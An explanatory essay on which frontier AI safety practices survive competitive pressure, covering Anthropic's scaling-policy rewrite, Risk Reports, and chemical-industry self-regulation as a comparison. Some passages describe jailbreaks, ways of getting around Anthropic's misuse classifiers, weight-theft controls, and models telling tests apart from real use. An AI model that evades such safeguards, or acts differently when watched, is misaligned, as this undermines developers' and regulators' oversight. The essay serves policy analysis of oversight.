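# Which frontier AI safety practices survive when they mainly serve outside verifiers

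## Safety practices and the people they serve

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For safety, they test new models for dangerous abilities, monitor how people use released models, publish documents about the risks, and promise in advance what they will do if a model proves too dangerous. Nearly all of this work began voluntarily, but a few jurisdictions have recently made parts of it a legal duty.

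Some safety work gives a developer's own engineers information they need. The rest mainly gives outsiders (regulators, customers, independent researchers, the public) grounds for believing that a model is safe. They have little other evidence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in a scientific assessment written with nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, found that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their models. Work that serves only outsiders is an obvious candidate for cuts when rivals are close and staff are short of time. Evidence on whether companies do cut it, and under what conditions, has been building up since 2023.

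### The main practices

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for software teams, defines an evaluation as a test in which the tester gives an AI system an input and applies a grading rule to the output. Most evaluations are part of everyday engineering. A product team writes them, runs them whenever it changes something, and reads the scores itself. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can give serious help with harms such as weapons development or cyberattacks. Safety staff run these, sometimes with outside experts, usually before release but also during training and after release. Executives use the results to decide whether and how to release the model. Evaluations also include red-teaming, in which people or automated systems play the attacker and, unlike a fixed list of questions, adapt their methods to the model they are testing.

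Monitoring means watching a model's use or behaviour after training to catch misuse and faults. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists several places where a company can do this: the hardware, the users' requests, the model's internal computations, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and the answers themselves. Monitoring continues for as long as the model is in use. Almost everyone who reads the results is an employee, and outsiders see only what the company later chooses or is required to report.

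A system card, which some companies call a model card, is a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The developer's research and safety teams write it for customers, researchers, journalists and regulators. It normally comes out on release day, after the developer has already decided to release the model.

A safety framework, also called a scaling policy, is a developer's published policy on which capabilities are dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Its core is usually a set of if-then commitments. For example, a company might commit to tightening its security, restricting access and monitoring use in real time if tests show that a model can meaningfully help novices make a biological weapon. The company's staff write the framework, its leadership approves it, and new versions come out at irregular intervals. Employees can use it to find out who decides what, and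 regulators and critics read it to see what they can hold the company to.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The idea is modeled on practice in aviation and nuclear engineering. A developer would write one when a model reaches a dangerous capability threshold, for whoever must approve the next step, inside or outside the company. In late 2025, Bengio and colleagues described adoption as limited and said it was contested whether the method suits general-purpose AI, although several leading developers mention safety cases in their frameworks.

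Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also publishes Risk Reports that assess the risk from all its models. Under its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a report comes out every three to six months, whether or not a new model is due. Internal experts draft it, and colleagues look for weaknesses in its methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve it. The board receives it with the internal criticism attached, at least 200 employees can read the full text, and the public gets a redacted version. In the report, Anthropic states the level of risk and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. Unlike a safety case, the report does not have to show that the models meet a standard.

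Outside reviewers, whom the developer does not employ, do several kinds of work. Evaluators may test a model before release, and embedded evaluators have access inside the company close to that of an employee. Experts may read a company's risk analysis and publish their opinion of it, and auditors may check whether the company followed its own procedures. Anthropic's policy provides for both expert review and procedural audits. Expert reviewers receive a nearly unredacted Risk Report, and Anthropic asks them for public comments within 30 days. The policy requires this review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management that helps oversee the company, requests it, or if a report covers models able to automate AI research and omits information a reader would need to judge its conclusions. Under the policy, auditors check roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed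 its procedures, but they do not assess the substantive outcomes.

### A test for whom a practice serves

Most of these practices can be sorted by whether the developer would still pay for them if customers could see the product but nobody outside could see the scores or documents. Those the developer would still pay for have engineering value. The rest produce evidence for outsiders, meaning material used mainly to let regulators, evaluators, customers or the public judge a developer's safety claims.

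A regression test checks that a system can still do everything it used to do. Anthropic advises that such tests should pass nearly 100% of the time, so that any drop in the score shows that something has broken. If an engineer rewrites the instructions for a coding assistant, sees the score drop, and repairs the fault, the company avoids complaints and a slow search for the cause, even though no outsider hears of it. In the spring of 2026, users reported that Claude's responses had got worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes in its products, all resolved by 20 April. Faults that reach users harm the developer directly, even when no regulator is involved. Still, a team may put off writing these tests because, according to the engineering guide, the costs come at the start and the benefits accumulate later.

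A public statement of compliance is at the other end, because it mainly serves outside readers. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 and describes it as an explanation of how the company fulfils its regulatory obligations in California and the European Union. It keeps a separate Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic has made the same split. It wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be. Neither company would have much reason to write the compliance documents if nobody outside could read them. Drafting one may force a company to settle who is responsible for what, but a short internal memo would do that with less work. The documents are still useful to regulators,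 who need a fixed text to hold a company to.

It is harder to say whom biology tests serve. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each tested a new model and could not rule out that it might help someone create biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that all three companies released the models with stronger security, tighter deployment controls and real-time monitoring. The test results therefore determined the safeguards. They also went into the system cards, where they supported the companies' public claim to have handled the risk responsibly.

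One practice can be valuable both to the developer and to outside verifiers, so each use of it has to be judged separately. A developer that wanted to avoid arming a terrorist would pay for some biology testing even in complete secrecy, because it could not otherwise tell which models needed the costly safeguards. It would have less reason to pay for the parts that mainly make the finding believable to a sceptic, such as an independent team repeating the work or a write-up detailed enough for outsiders to check. OpenAI distinguishes scalable evaluations, which it runs on every covered model before deployment, from the expert red-teaming and "resource-intensive third party evaluations" that it uses to validate their results. A company under pressure could keep the cheap screening, drop much of the validation, and still include a biology section in its next system card.

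Public goals are another hard case for the test. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety targets on which it grades itself. It hopes the list will act as a forcing function, making staff finish work they would otherwise put off, and it admits that such work can conflict with immediate commercial priorities. It also says that many of the goals need people in different departments to coordinate across reporting lines. If the roadmap works as hoped, the company benefits internally, but only because outsiders are watching, so the benefit does not count as engineering value in the sense used here.

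### Decay, hollowing out and persistence

A practice decays when a company does it later, less often or with less effort, or stops. The observable signs are dates and intervals. For example, Anthropic disclosed in its log of policy versions in October 2024 that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. The new version of the policy lengthened the interval to six months so that teams would not rush the work. The three-day delay matters very little, but halving the required frequency is a larger change. Anthropic argued that the longer interval would lead to better tests, and whether the change counts as decay depends on whether it did. The same entry also records a shortfall of effort, as some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step.

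Hollowing out is harder to spot because the document or procedure remains but shows or requires less, so somebody has to compare two versions to find it. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to its ASL-3 Security Standard, the protection it requires for models above a certain danger level. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats the standard had to withstand. The new footnote excluded sophisticated insiders generally, along with state-compromised ones, so the standard covered less under the same name. This example is easy to cite because Anthropic announced the change, but companies may not announce every change. The silent revision rate is the share of material changes to a framework's commitments that the developer's own account of the revision does not identify.

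An organisation's conduct can also drift away from its written rules while the rules stay as strong as ever, which is called decoupling. It takes an audit, a leak or an incident to reveal this, because comparing texts will not.

A practice persists if it continues with its content intact. Evidence of persistence would be the same work done on schedule and in comparable detail across several releases, including some where the findings were unwelcome or a rival had just pulled ahead. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to report on the risk of sabotage by each later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and in February 2026 it published a report for Claude Opus 4.6. This is weak evidence of persistence because the practice was repeated only once, within a few months.

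### What a practice costs, and what a bad result costs

Whom a practice serves is unlikely to fully explain whether it survives, because practices also differ in how much money, work and computing power they require. Software checks that grade code are fast and cheap, and Anthropic suggests that 20 to 50 simple tasks are enough for a first set of tests. Human experts are slow and expensive. Filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs use extra computing power on live traffic. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so reliable testing before release takes more work than it did.

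Even a test that is cheap to run can have serious consequences for the company if the result is unfavourable. A failed regression test means some repair work, but a failed dangerous-capability evaluation can delay a flagship product. In the framework versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, OpenAI required safeguards and security controls for a model at its "High" level, and at "Critical" it would halt further development until specified safeguards were in place. Meta would not release a model at its "High" level and would stop development at "Critical". Inconclusive results can also lead to restrictions, since OpenAI has at times treated a model as over a threshold merely because it could not rule this out. These consequences give a company a reason to test less rigorously or to interpret ambiguous scores generously.

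Companies' published safety policies offer a hint of this. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks. All twelve provide for accountability and for updating the policy. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Only seven include an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities when testing it. The more demanding promises are rarer, but the tally is a crude measure because it counts a vague intention the same as a firm rule. Some of the companies, including NVIDIA and Cohere, also wrote frameworks with a different focus.

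The entries in the last column of the table are rough judgements about typical cases.

| Practice | Inside use | Outside use | Cost of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression test | Catches faults before users do | Almost none | Low: engineers repair the fault |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Shows which safeguards a model needs | Supports the safety claims in the system card | High: new safeguards, delay or a halt |
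| Monitoring | Finds misuse and faults in live use | Supplies data for incident reports | Moderate, and higher if the law requires a report |
| System card | Gives staff a record of what they tested | Lets customers and researchers judge a release | Moderate: criticism and wary customers |
| Safety framework | Settles in advance who decides, and on what grounds | Gives critics and regulators a text to hold the company to | High if a threshold forces a halt, otherwise low |
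| Safety case | Exposes gaps in the argument before a decision | Lets a reviewer check the reasoning | High: without a sound case the release should wait |
| Risk Report | Gives leaders one view of risk across all models | States the level of risk publicly | Moderate to high: a public admission of serious risk |
| Outside review | Finds errors that staff missed | Provides a judgement the company did not write | High: a published disagreement |

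### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

- **September 2023.** Anthropic published the first safety framework, following an idea that METR had introduced the same year. In it, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recalls, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level.
- **May 2024.** Sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit to publish frameworks of their own. By METR's count four more joined later, and twelve companies had published one by December 2025.
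- **1 January 2026.** California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also known as SB 53, came into force and made a published framework a legal duty for large frontier developers.
- **24 February 2026.** Anthropic replaced its policy with what Anthropic calls a "comprehensive rewrite", which introduced the Risk Reports and the Roadmap.
- **28 May 2026.** OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with the California law and with the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act.

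## The view that competition weakens voluntary commitments

Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause lasted until the February 2026 rewrite, and some critics had long expected the company to drop it. They hold that a company in a race keeps a safety commitment only while it is easy to keep. In July 2024 two policy writers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, argued that scaling policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Brittney Gallagher (2026), in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, treats that as a prediction that came true. She writes for The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies.

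Hermle and Leicht argue that the investors and suppliers of computing power who fund training runs will not tolerate commitments that reduce their returns. Even a developer that begins with safety as its main concern must therefore act like a profit maximiser or lose the resources it needs to stay at the frontier. They also argued that the public would not punish a company for lagging on safety, noting that Meta then had no scaling policy and that its AI business did not seem to have suffered. Meta has since published one, so outside pressure evidently has some effect, although publishing a framework is much easier than following it.

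In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) focuses on what Anthropic had led people to believe. An earlier version of the policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was passing a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, since Anthropic would add little to the risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Mowshowitz reads the new version as letting Anthropic cross a threshold first unless its rivals have explicitly agreed to hold back. The new version keeps a promise to delay, but Axios reported in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (March 2026) that the promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing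 ahead".

Supporters of scaling policies had conceded part of this from the start. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) called the policies a first step and predicted that voluntary commitments would not adequately contain the risks. Another early advocate's essay, *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, said the policies could not replace regulation.

### The argument and its premises

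The argument has four premises. Producing evidence takes time and can delay a release, outsiders cannot easily tell good evidence from poor, developers who skip the work gain an advantage over those who do it, and developers can rewrite their own commitments. If all four are true, the amount of work done mainly for outsiders should fall as competition intensifies.

The claim about time has good support. Commenting on the 2026 policy, Chris Painter of METR said Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing risk were not keeping pace with the models. In the same month, Google released an update to Gemini's Deep Think mode that scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro on a reasoning test. When The Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google first pointed to those for the older model and later added that it had run further safety tests. Even if it had,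 it released the update before outsiders could read about them.

Some evidence helps to sell the product, though. Leicht observes in *Problems in the AI Eval Political Economy* that alarming capability results attract attention and suggest that the model is powerful, so developers have a reason to feature them. Tests of how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use attract less attention. Competition may therefore change which evidence a company produces as well as how much.

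Leicht also explains why outsiders give so little credit for careful testing. When an evaluator reports that a model did something dangerous under particular conditions, readers who were already worried notice the dangerous act, sceptics notice that the tester set up the conditions, and neither group changes its mind. A company that pays for a better test may therefore persuade no more people than a company with a worse one. This premise is weaker when a commitment contains a number that outsiders can check. For example, xAI had published a numerical limit on how often a model could lie on a certain test, and critics quickly noticed when it released a coding model that exceeded the limit.

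Whether rivals gain is harder to establish. Axios reported that the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude after Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified networks. But Anthropic also rose to the top of Apple's App Store download charts in the following days. Customers can understand such a refusal from a headline, but a more thorough biology evaluation is unlikely to win many subscribers.

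Anthropic's record seems to count against the premise that keeping safety commitments makes a developer fall behind. Gallagher calls Anthropic's old policy the strongest safety commitment any frontier developer had made, yet Mowshowitz says that by early 2026 the company's models were "very clearly the frontier". The critics' best answer is that the policy had never forced a pause. Oliver Habryka, a persistent critic of the company, had opened a prediction market on whether the policy would ever force one, and the price had fallen to about zero. Nobody has yet seen what a frontier developer loses by keeping a very demanding promise. The premise therefore depends mostly on what executives expect to lose, though that expectation may be enough to change their behaviour.

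Everyone agrees that a company can rewrite its own policy, but people disagree about the consequences. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. Drake Thomas, who works there, concedes that many staff presented the commitments as firmer than they proved to be, and counts himself among those who acted poorly. Anthropic broke the commitments and accepted the public anger that followed. Mowshowitz expects the new goals to put less pressure on the company, because missing a goal looks less bad than breaking a promise.

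Much safety work falls outside the argument. Hermle and Leicht exempt technical research that makes models more predictable or better at following instructions, since customers want that anyway. Leicht adds that assurance services covering a narrower set of risks have their own market demand and need no political support. On this reasoning, regression tests and much misuse monitoring should last, but developers would likely drop independent replication, write-ups detailed enough to check, and above all promises to stop.

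### Why the form can outlast the content

A company that wants to do less can say so openly, as Anthropic did about pausing, but organisations often keep up appearances instead. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because society expects it, and that they gain legitimacy and resources by doing so. These structures often get in the way of the work, so organisations decouple them from what they do each day and discourage close inspection. In one of their examples, hospitals try to ignore information about how many patients they cure.

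Meyer and Rowan expected this mainly where outsiders struggle to judge the product. It is much harder, for example, to tell what a school has taught than to inspect a car. With AI, users soon notice when a coding assistant gets worse, but a claim that a model poses little catastrophic risk is at least as hard to check as a school's results.

Inspection does not necessarily solve the problem. Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors who cannot easily observe performance tend to check an organisation's own system of controls instead. The audit can then become a ritual that reassures everybody while revealing little. Gallagher has a similar worry about the framework Anthropic wrote for California's law. She argues that an auditor would probably find that the company had followed the framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass.

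Diane Vaughan's study of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, offered a more innocent explanation for hidden decline. She called it structural secrecy. Work in a large organisation is so specialised that no department sees what all the small departures from the rules add up to, even when no one conceals anything.

Decoupling and structural secrecy predict different patterns of disclosure, which outsiders can measure. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) points out that decoupling implies changes unfavourable to a company's image will be less visible than favourable ones. Structural secrecy implies patchy disclosure that favours neither kind, because the people who write a changelog record the changes they intended and miss those they didn't notice. A security team might drop or add a requirement without the person writing the announcement hearing about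 it.

In Zhu's count of framework revisions, companies did not identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings in their accounts of the changes. The higher rate for weakenings is consistent with decoupling. But a company has no reason to hide an improvement, so the unidentified strengthenings look more like the result of Vaughan's mechanism. Both mechanisms probably contribute.

### A test in the chemical industry

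King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), studied a voluntary programme in an industry on which outsiders had good data. The US chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, as public opinion of the industry fell after events such as the deadly accident at Bhopal in India. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes called for firms to keep reducing waste, for example, but did not specify by how much. Each firm assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No third party had to verify the report, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

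The study covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox took each plant's emissions from a federal register of toxic releases and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They calculated a plant's relative emissions by subtracting the total a regression predicted for a plant of its size and sector in that year from its actual weighted total. A firm's score was the average of its plants' relative emissions, weighted by plant size, and its improvement was the fall in that score from one year to the next.

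Dirtier firms were more likely to be members of the programme. In the main regressions, members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. They were therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm and more confident that it did no good. The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half, but the decline sped up after 1990 only among non-members.

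Later work found a worse result for pollution and a much better one for accidents. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger objected in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution* that the firms that joined might have differed from the rest in ways the main regressions missed. They also objected that the production figures were unreliable, since a plant whose output fell by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80 on the form. The published version of their study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution* (2013), corrected for self-selection and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Yet Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) found in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* that the same programme reduced accidents by 69.3%, or 2.99 a year for every 100 plants, though a different statistical method gave a reduction of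 only 0.66 a year for every 100 plants.

An accident can wreck the firm's own plant, while neighbours bear much of the harm from pollution. The contrast fits the idea that firms carry out the parts of a code that serve their own interests, though neither study tested this. Membership also seems to have helped reputations, since Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to the others after the programme began.

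King and Lenox hoped that outside verification would let Responsible Care fulfil its promise. The programme made third-party certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) detected no average effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Power's account of audits would lead us to expect these results. Responsible Care has lasted, and the American Chemistry Council, the industry association, still publicises the programme's third-party audits in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025).

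The lesson applies only partly to AI. The studies measured pollution and accidents, so they show that a code can leave conduct unchanged but reveal little about whether firms stop producing evidence. Researchers could also compare members with hundreds of non-members, whereas most leading AI developers now have a safety framework, leaving few without one for comparison. No public register records the catastrophic risk from AI models, so poor performance is easier to hide than it was in the chemical industry.

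AI has the advantage of fewer companies, since a dozen can watch one another more easily than 1,500 can. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with self-regulation in American nuclear power, which had a good safety record. The nuclear industry had few companies, and regulation limited competition between them, but a federal regulator could also shut a plant down.

### Other reasons a commitment might weaken

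If competition is the cause, the pattern should differ from what other causes would produce. We would expect companies to weaken commitments to work with little engineering value, mostly around the time of rivals' launches or of test results that would be expensive to act on, and not to replace those commitments with anything equally strong.

A company may have changed its commitments because it learned that its first design was bad. Thomas says setting precise thresholds years in advance proved extremely hard and led to misplaced priorities, and even Habryka calls the old Anthropic policy unworkable. If learning explains a change, the company should tighten some commitments as well as loosen others, state what was wrong, and adopt a replacement that addresses it. Thomas points to one addition, a duty to report on the risks of some models that Anthropic uses only internally. He also says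 staff were discussing something like the new policy by January 2025, more than a year before it appeared. That timing is evidence against a hasty response to one rival's release, but it does not rule out slower competitive pressure.

If developers were withholding information for security, details of biology tests or of defences against theft would disappear from public documents, but trusted reviewers would still see them. Anthropic's practice of giving expert reviewers a nearly complete Risk Report fits this pattern. Security concerns would not explain dropping a deadline or a promise to pause.

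Lawyers may also advise a company to promise less once a regulator can enforce the promise. If so, the wording should soften around the date a law takes effect, mostly in the documents the law covers, while the company's conduct stays much the same. Anthropic published its California framework just before the state's law came into force. Gallagher notes that the framework defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them, as the voluntary policy of the time did. She interprets this as the company minimising its obligations, but ordinary legal caution would have produced a similar document. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for companies of this size, so any caution is probably more about lawsuits or reputation than the fine.

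Some Anthropic staff stress political change as the explanation. Sam Bowman, a researcher there, says the company misjudged how favourable conditions for policy and coordination would be by 2026. Thomas says Anthropic meant its early commitments partly as a model for regulation, and that they failed at this partly because political will changed. If this explanation is right, companies would be likely to abandon the promises that depended on government action at about the same time, whatever their position in the race, and to restore them if governments regain interest. However, politics and competition are hard to separate because the companies lobby. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that AI companies had stalled broad regulation for years and that the race was therefore "their fault".

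## The view that public goals and reports help the company itself

Many critics thought Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 to escape a promise that had become inconvenient. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says parts of the old policy did harm but other parts produced safety work the company would otherwise have neglected. If he is right, publishing goals and reports can make a developer better at its own safety work, so a developer that cares about safety has reason to keep publishing them even in a close race.

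Karnofsky made his case in an essay published the same day as the new policy, and said he was writing for himself and not for Anthropic. He had worked with METR in 2023 to develop and promote the idea of scaling policies, started advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted one, and joined full time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. But he saw firsthand how staff tried to meet them, which makes his account valuable, although outsiders can check little of it.

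### What the policies were for

According to Karnofsky, scaling policies had three goals. The first was to pressure companies to prepare safeguards. If a company has publicly said that a model with certain abilities is unsafe without certain safeguards, it will work hard to have them ready, because falling short would be embarrassing. The second was to try out practices that governments could later require, since legislators are more willing to mandate what companies already do. The third was to build agreement about which risks were real and what would reduce them.

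He argues that none of these goals needed an unbreakable promise. He says a large voluntary pause was never a core aim, and METR's 2023 introduction to the idea already suggested an escape clause for developers with reckless rivals, like the one in Anthropic's old policy. He concedes that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

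Karnofsky wants as much risk reduction as possible for each unit of "business pain". He argues that when a requirement is burdensome and does little for safety, the people carrying it out tend to follow its wording and forget its purpose. It also takes up time that safety staff could use better, and it can turn the rest of the company against safety rules in general. He concludes that the best forcing function is a goal that is ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial, meaning it is still worth the effort compared with other safety work the same people could be doing. To illustrate why the goal should be achievable, he says he would run a five-kilometre race faster if he were trying to beat his own record than the world record.

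### How three of Anthropic's goals turned out

Karnofsky's main success story concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its safety training. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, almost anyone could find a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly every question in a subject. The company committed to making its models "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" them once they could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. This commitment was part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections Anthropic activated in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4.

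To meet the standard, Anthropic relied mainly on Constitutional Classifiers, a system described in its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Staff first write a "constitution" that sorts uses of the model into prohibited, sensitive but permissible, and clearly permissible. They use it to generate artificial conversations of each kind, then train separate language models on these examples. The trained models monitor all of Claude's inputs and outputs in real time and block prohibited material.

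A sales team would have little reason to ask for such a system, which uses extra computing power and sometimes blocks legitimate customers. Karnofsky says researchers gave it priority largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks, but he puts more weight on what the rest of the company did afterwards. Engineers had to build the classifiers into live products and keep them working as the products changed. Others had to reduce running costs, deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and ensure that partners offering Claude on their own platforms ran the same checks. Many of these people were busy with other work or had their own opinions about what was dangerous. Everyone knew that the target was public and that leadership supported it, so people resisted decisions that endangered it. The Responsible Scaling Officer also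 met regularly with people from many departments to coordinate the work.

The classifiers seem to have worked fairly well. In a public challenge against an earlier version, 339 people got past them on the first harmful question, but only four obtained answers to all eight, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). The version Anthropic deployed in its products was smaller and designed to block fewer legitimate requests, so it may have been easier to beat. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) states that the company had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak since the launch.

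Karnofsky is confident that Anthropic would not have reached this level of protection without something like its policy, though he is unsure whether the goal was worth so much effort. Only insiders can judge what would have happened without the policy. Anthropic reports that some other companies have since introduced similar filters for biological weapons. They may have been following Anthropic's example, as the policy was meant to encourage, or developers may build such filters even under a less demanding policy.

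Karnofsky calls the effect on security mixed. The ASL-3 security standard focused on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the company's safeguards. Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls. The most unusual one limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. The files are so large that copying them out under this limit would take a long time, giving the company a chance to notice.

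Anthropic described this limit as a forcing function. Staff had to find out how data was flowing out of internal systems before they could restrict it, and what they learned helped them detect and respond to intrusions. Karnofsky thinks the limit was a reasonable bet, but he worries that focusing on model weights led the company to neglect many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

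Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought that even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard didn't cover such employees, and he thinks Anthropic probably met that weaker requirement even without the limit on outgoing data. The company adopted the weaker reading in the footnote it amended in May 2025. The standard's effect on staffing is also hard to judge. Anthropic anticipated in the standard that 5–10% of employees would work on security, and it reported 5.2%, including "security-adjacent" roles.

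Preparation for the level after ASL-3 went badly. The old policy left the details of ASL-4 and ASL-5 largely open, but people generally understood that Anthropic would have to protect its weights against state-backed attackers. Leadership saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be much the same. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirements would not apply soon, and they lost the urgency that had driven the work on ASL-3.

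He also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, because the opposite finding would have obliged the company to pause or slow down alone. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements as a result. His account of the pressure is probably the most credible part of his testimony because it reflects badly on his employer, although it also supports the change he wanted. It supports the concern that people will feel pressure to avoid test results that trigger burdensome consequences.

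### A report that staff kept using

When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it wanted a written explanation, for its board and the public, of why it believed it met the standard for preventing misuse. Karnofsky, who worked on this safeguards report, says that gathering information from many parts of the company in one place showed the writers where the biggest weaknesses remained and which parts of their argument mattered most.

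The redacted public version shows some of what this involved. The policy gave no number for "robust", so the writers first had to define it. They took it to mean that Anthropic had to identify the most likely ways AI could help someone make a weapon and put significant obstacles in the way, though they acknowledged that a stricter reader might want protection against every path to harm. They then considered how an attacker might get around the safeguards, for instance by buying a secret jailbreak or abusing a trusted customer's account. They admitted that protection was weaker against attackers who needed only a little guidance or who took an approach Anthropic had not concentrated on, and that much of their best evidence came from classifiers that differed from those in the product.

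Anthropic also forecast that highly effective universal jailbreaks would be publicly available on no more than 10–20% of days. It promised to reassess the whole argument at least once a year.

Karnofsky says the report kept influencing decisions after it was finished. When colleagues considered exempting a customer from the classifiers or changing how the classifiers worked, someone often said they would have to explain the change in the next update. He likes this because it discourages changes that increase risk but still lets the company make them when it has a good reason.

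The next update, the February 2026 Risk Report, came about nine months later, within the promised year. Anthropic returned to its forecast and said it knew of no highly effective universal jailbreak that had been public during the period. But it admitted that it had taken longer than it had hoped to fix the ones researchers reported privately. It also listed its significant changes, with one redacted. For example, large organisations no longer received blanket exemptions from the classifiers, and only employees who could show a need were now exempt.

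One change on the list shows that having to explain a decision publicly doesn't always protect a safeguard that staff have stopped finding useful. In 2025 Anthropic described offline monitoring, a slower and more thorough check of past conversations, as an "important backstop" to the real-time classifiers. In 2026 it disclosed that it had "de-emphasized" this measure because the results had not been actionable enough to make it a priority. Its explanation was a single sentence, which gave outsiders no way to judge the decision.

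It is also unclear how much the public version contributed. An internal memo to the board might have exposed the same weak points. But outsiders can ask about a published forecast the following year, which makes it harder for staff to quietly forget than a memo. Anthropic quoted its old forecast and reported both the good and the bad results, which is some evidence for Karnofsky's view.

### Why Anthropic replaced the binding conditions

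Karnofsky thinks the old policy's if-then commitments had to do three jobs at once: set out publicly what would make AI safe, provide a structure for assessing risk in public, and give Anthropic's staff targets. Making AI safe worldwide may require far more than one company can achieve by a certain date, so a list of what it requires made a poor set of targets. In the new policy, recommendations for the whole industry cover what would make AI safe, Risk Reports assess risk in public, and the Frontier Safety Roadmap sets targets for staff.

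Karnofsky had also concluded that there would be no clear moment when a pause made sense. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its model's biological risk was low. More than nine months later, despite an expensive randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects this "grey zone" to last a long time. He thinks a company that paused alone during it would look alarmist and would probably help its rivals raise money and recruit staff. He can imagine circumstances in which a pause would be right, but he does not trust himself to define them in advance.

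Anthropic's official announcement gave similar reasons: the ambiguous evidence, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements at the higher levels that one company could hardly meet alone. Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to comply with, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Karnofsky puts less emphasis on politics. He says that by February 2026 it had long been clear that strong regulation was unlikely, and that the rewrite mainly corrected design flaws. He had been pushing for it since February 2025.

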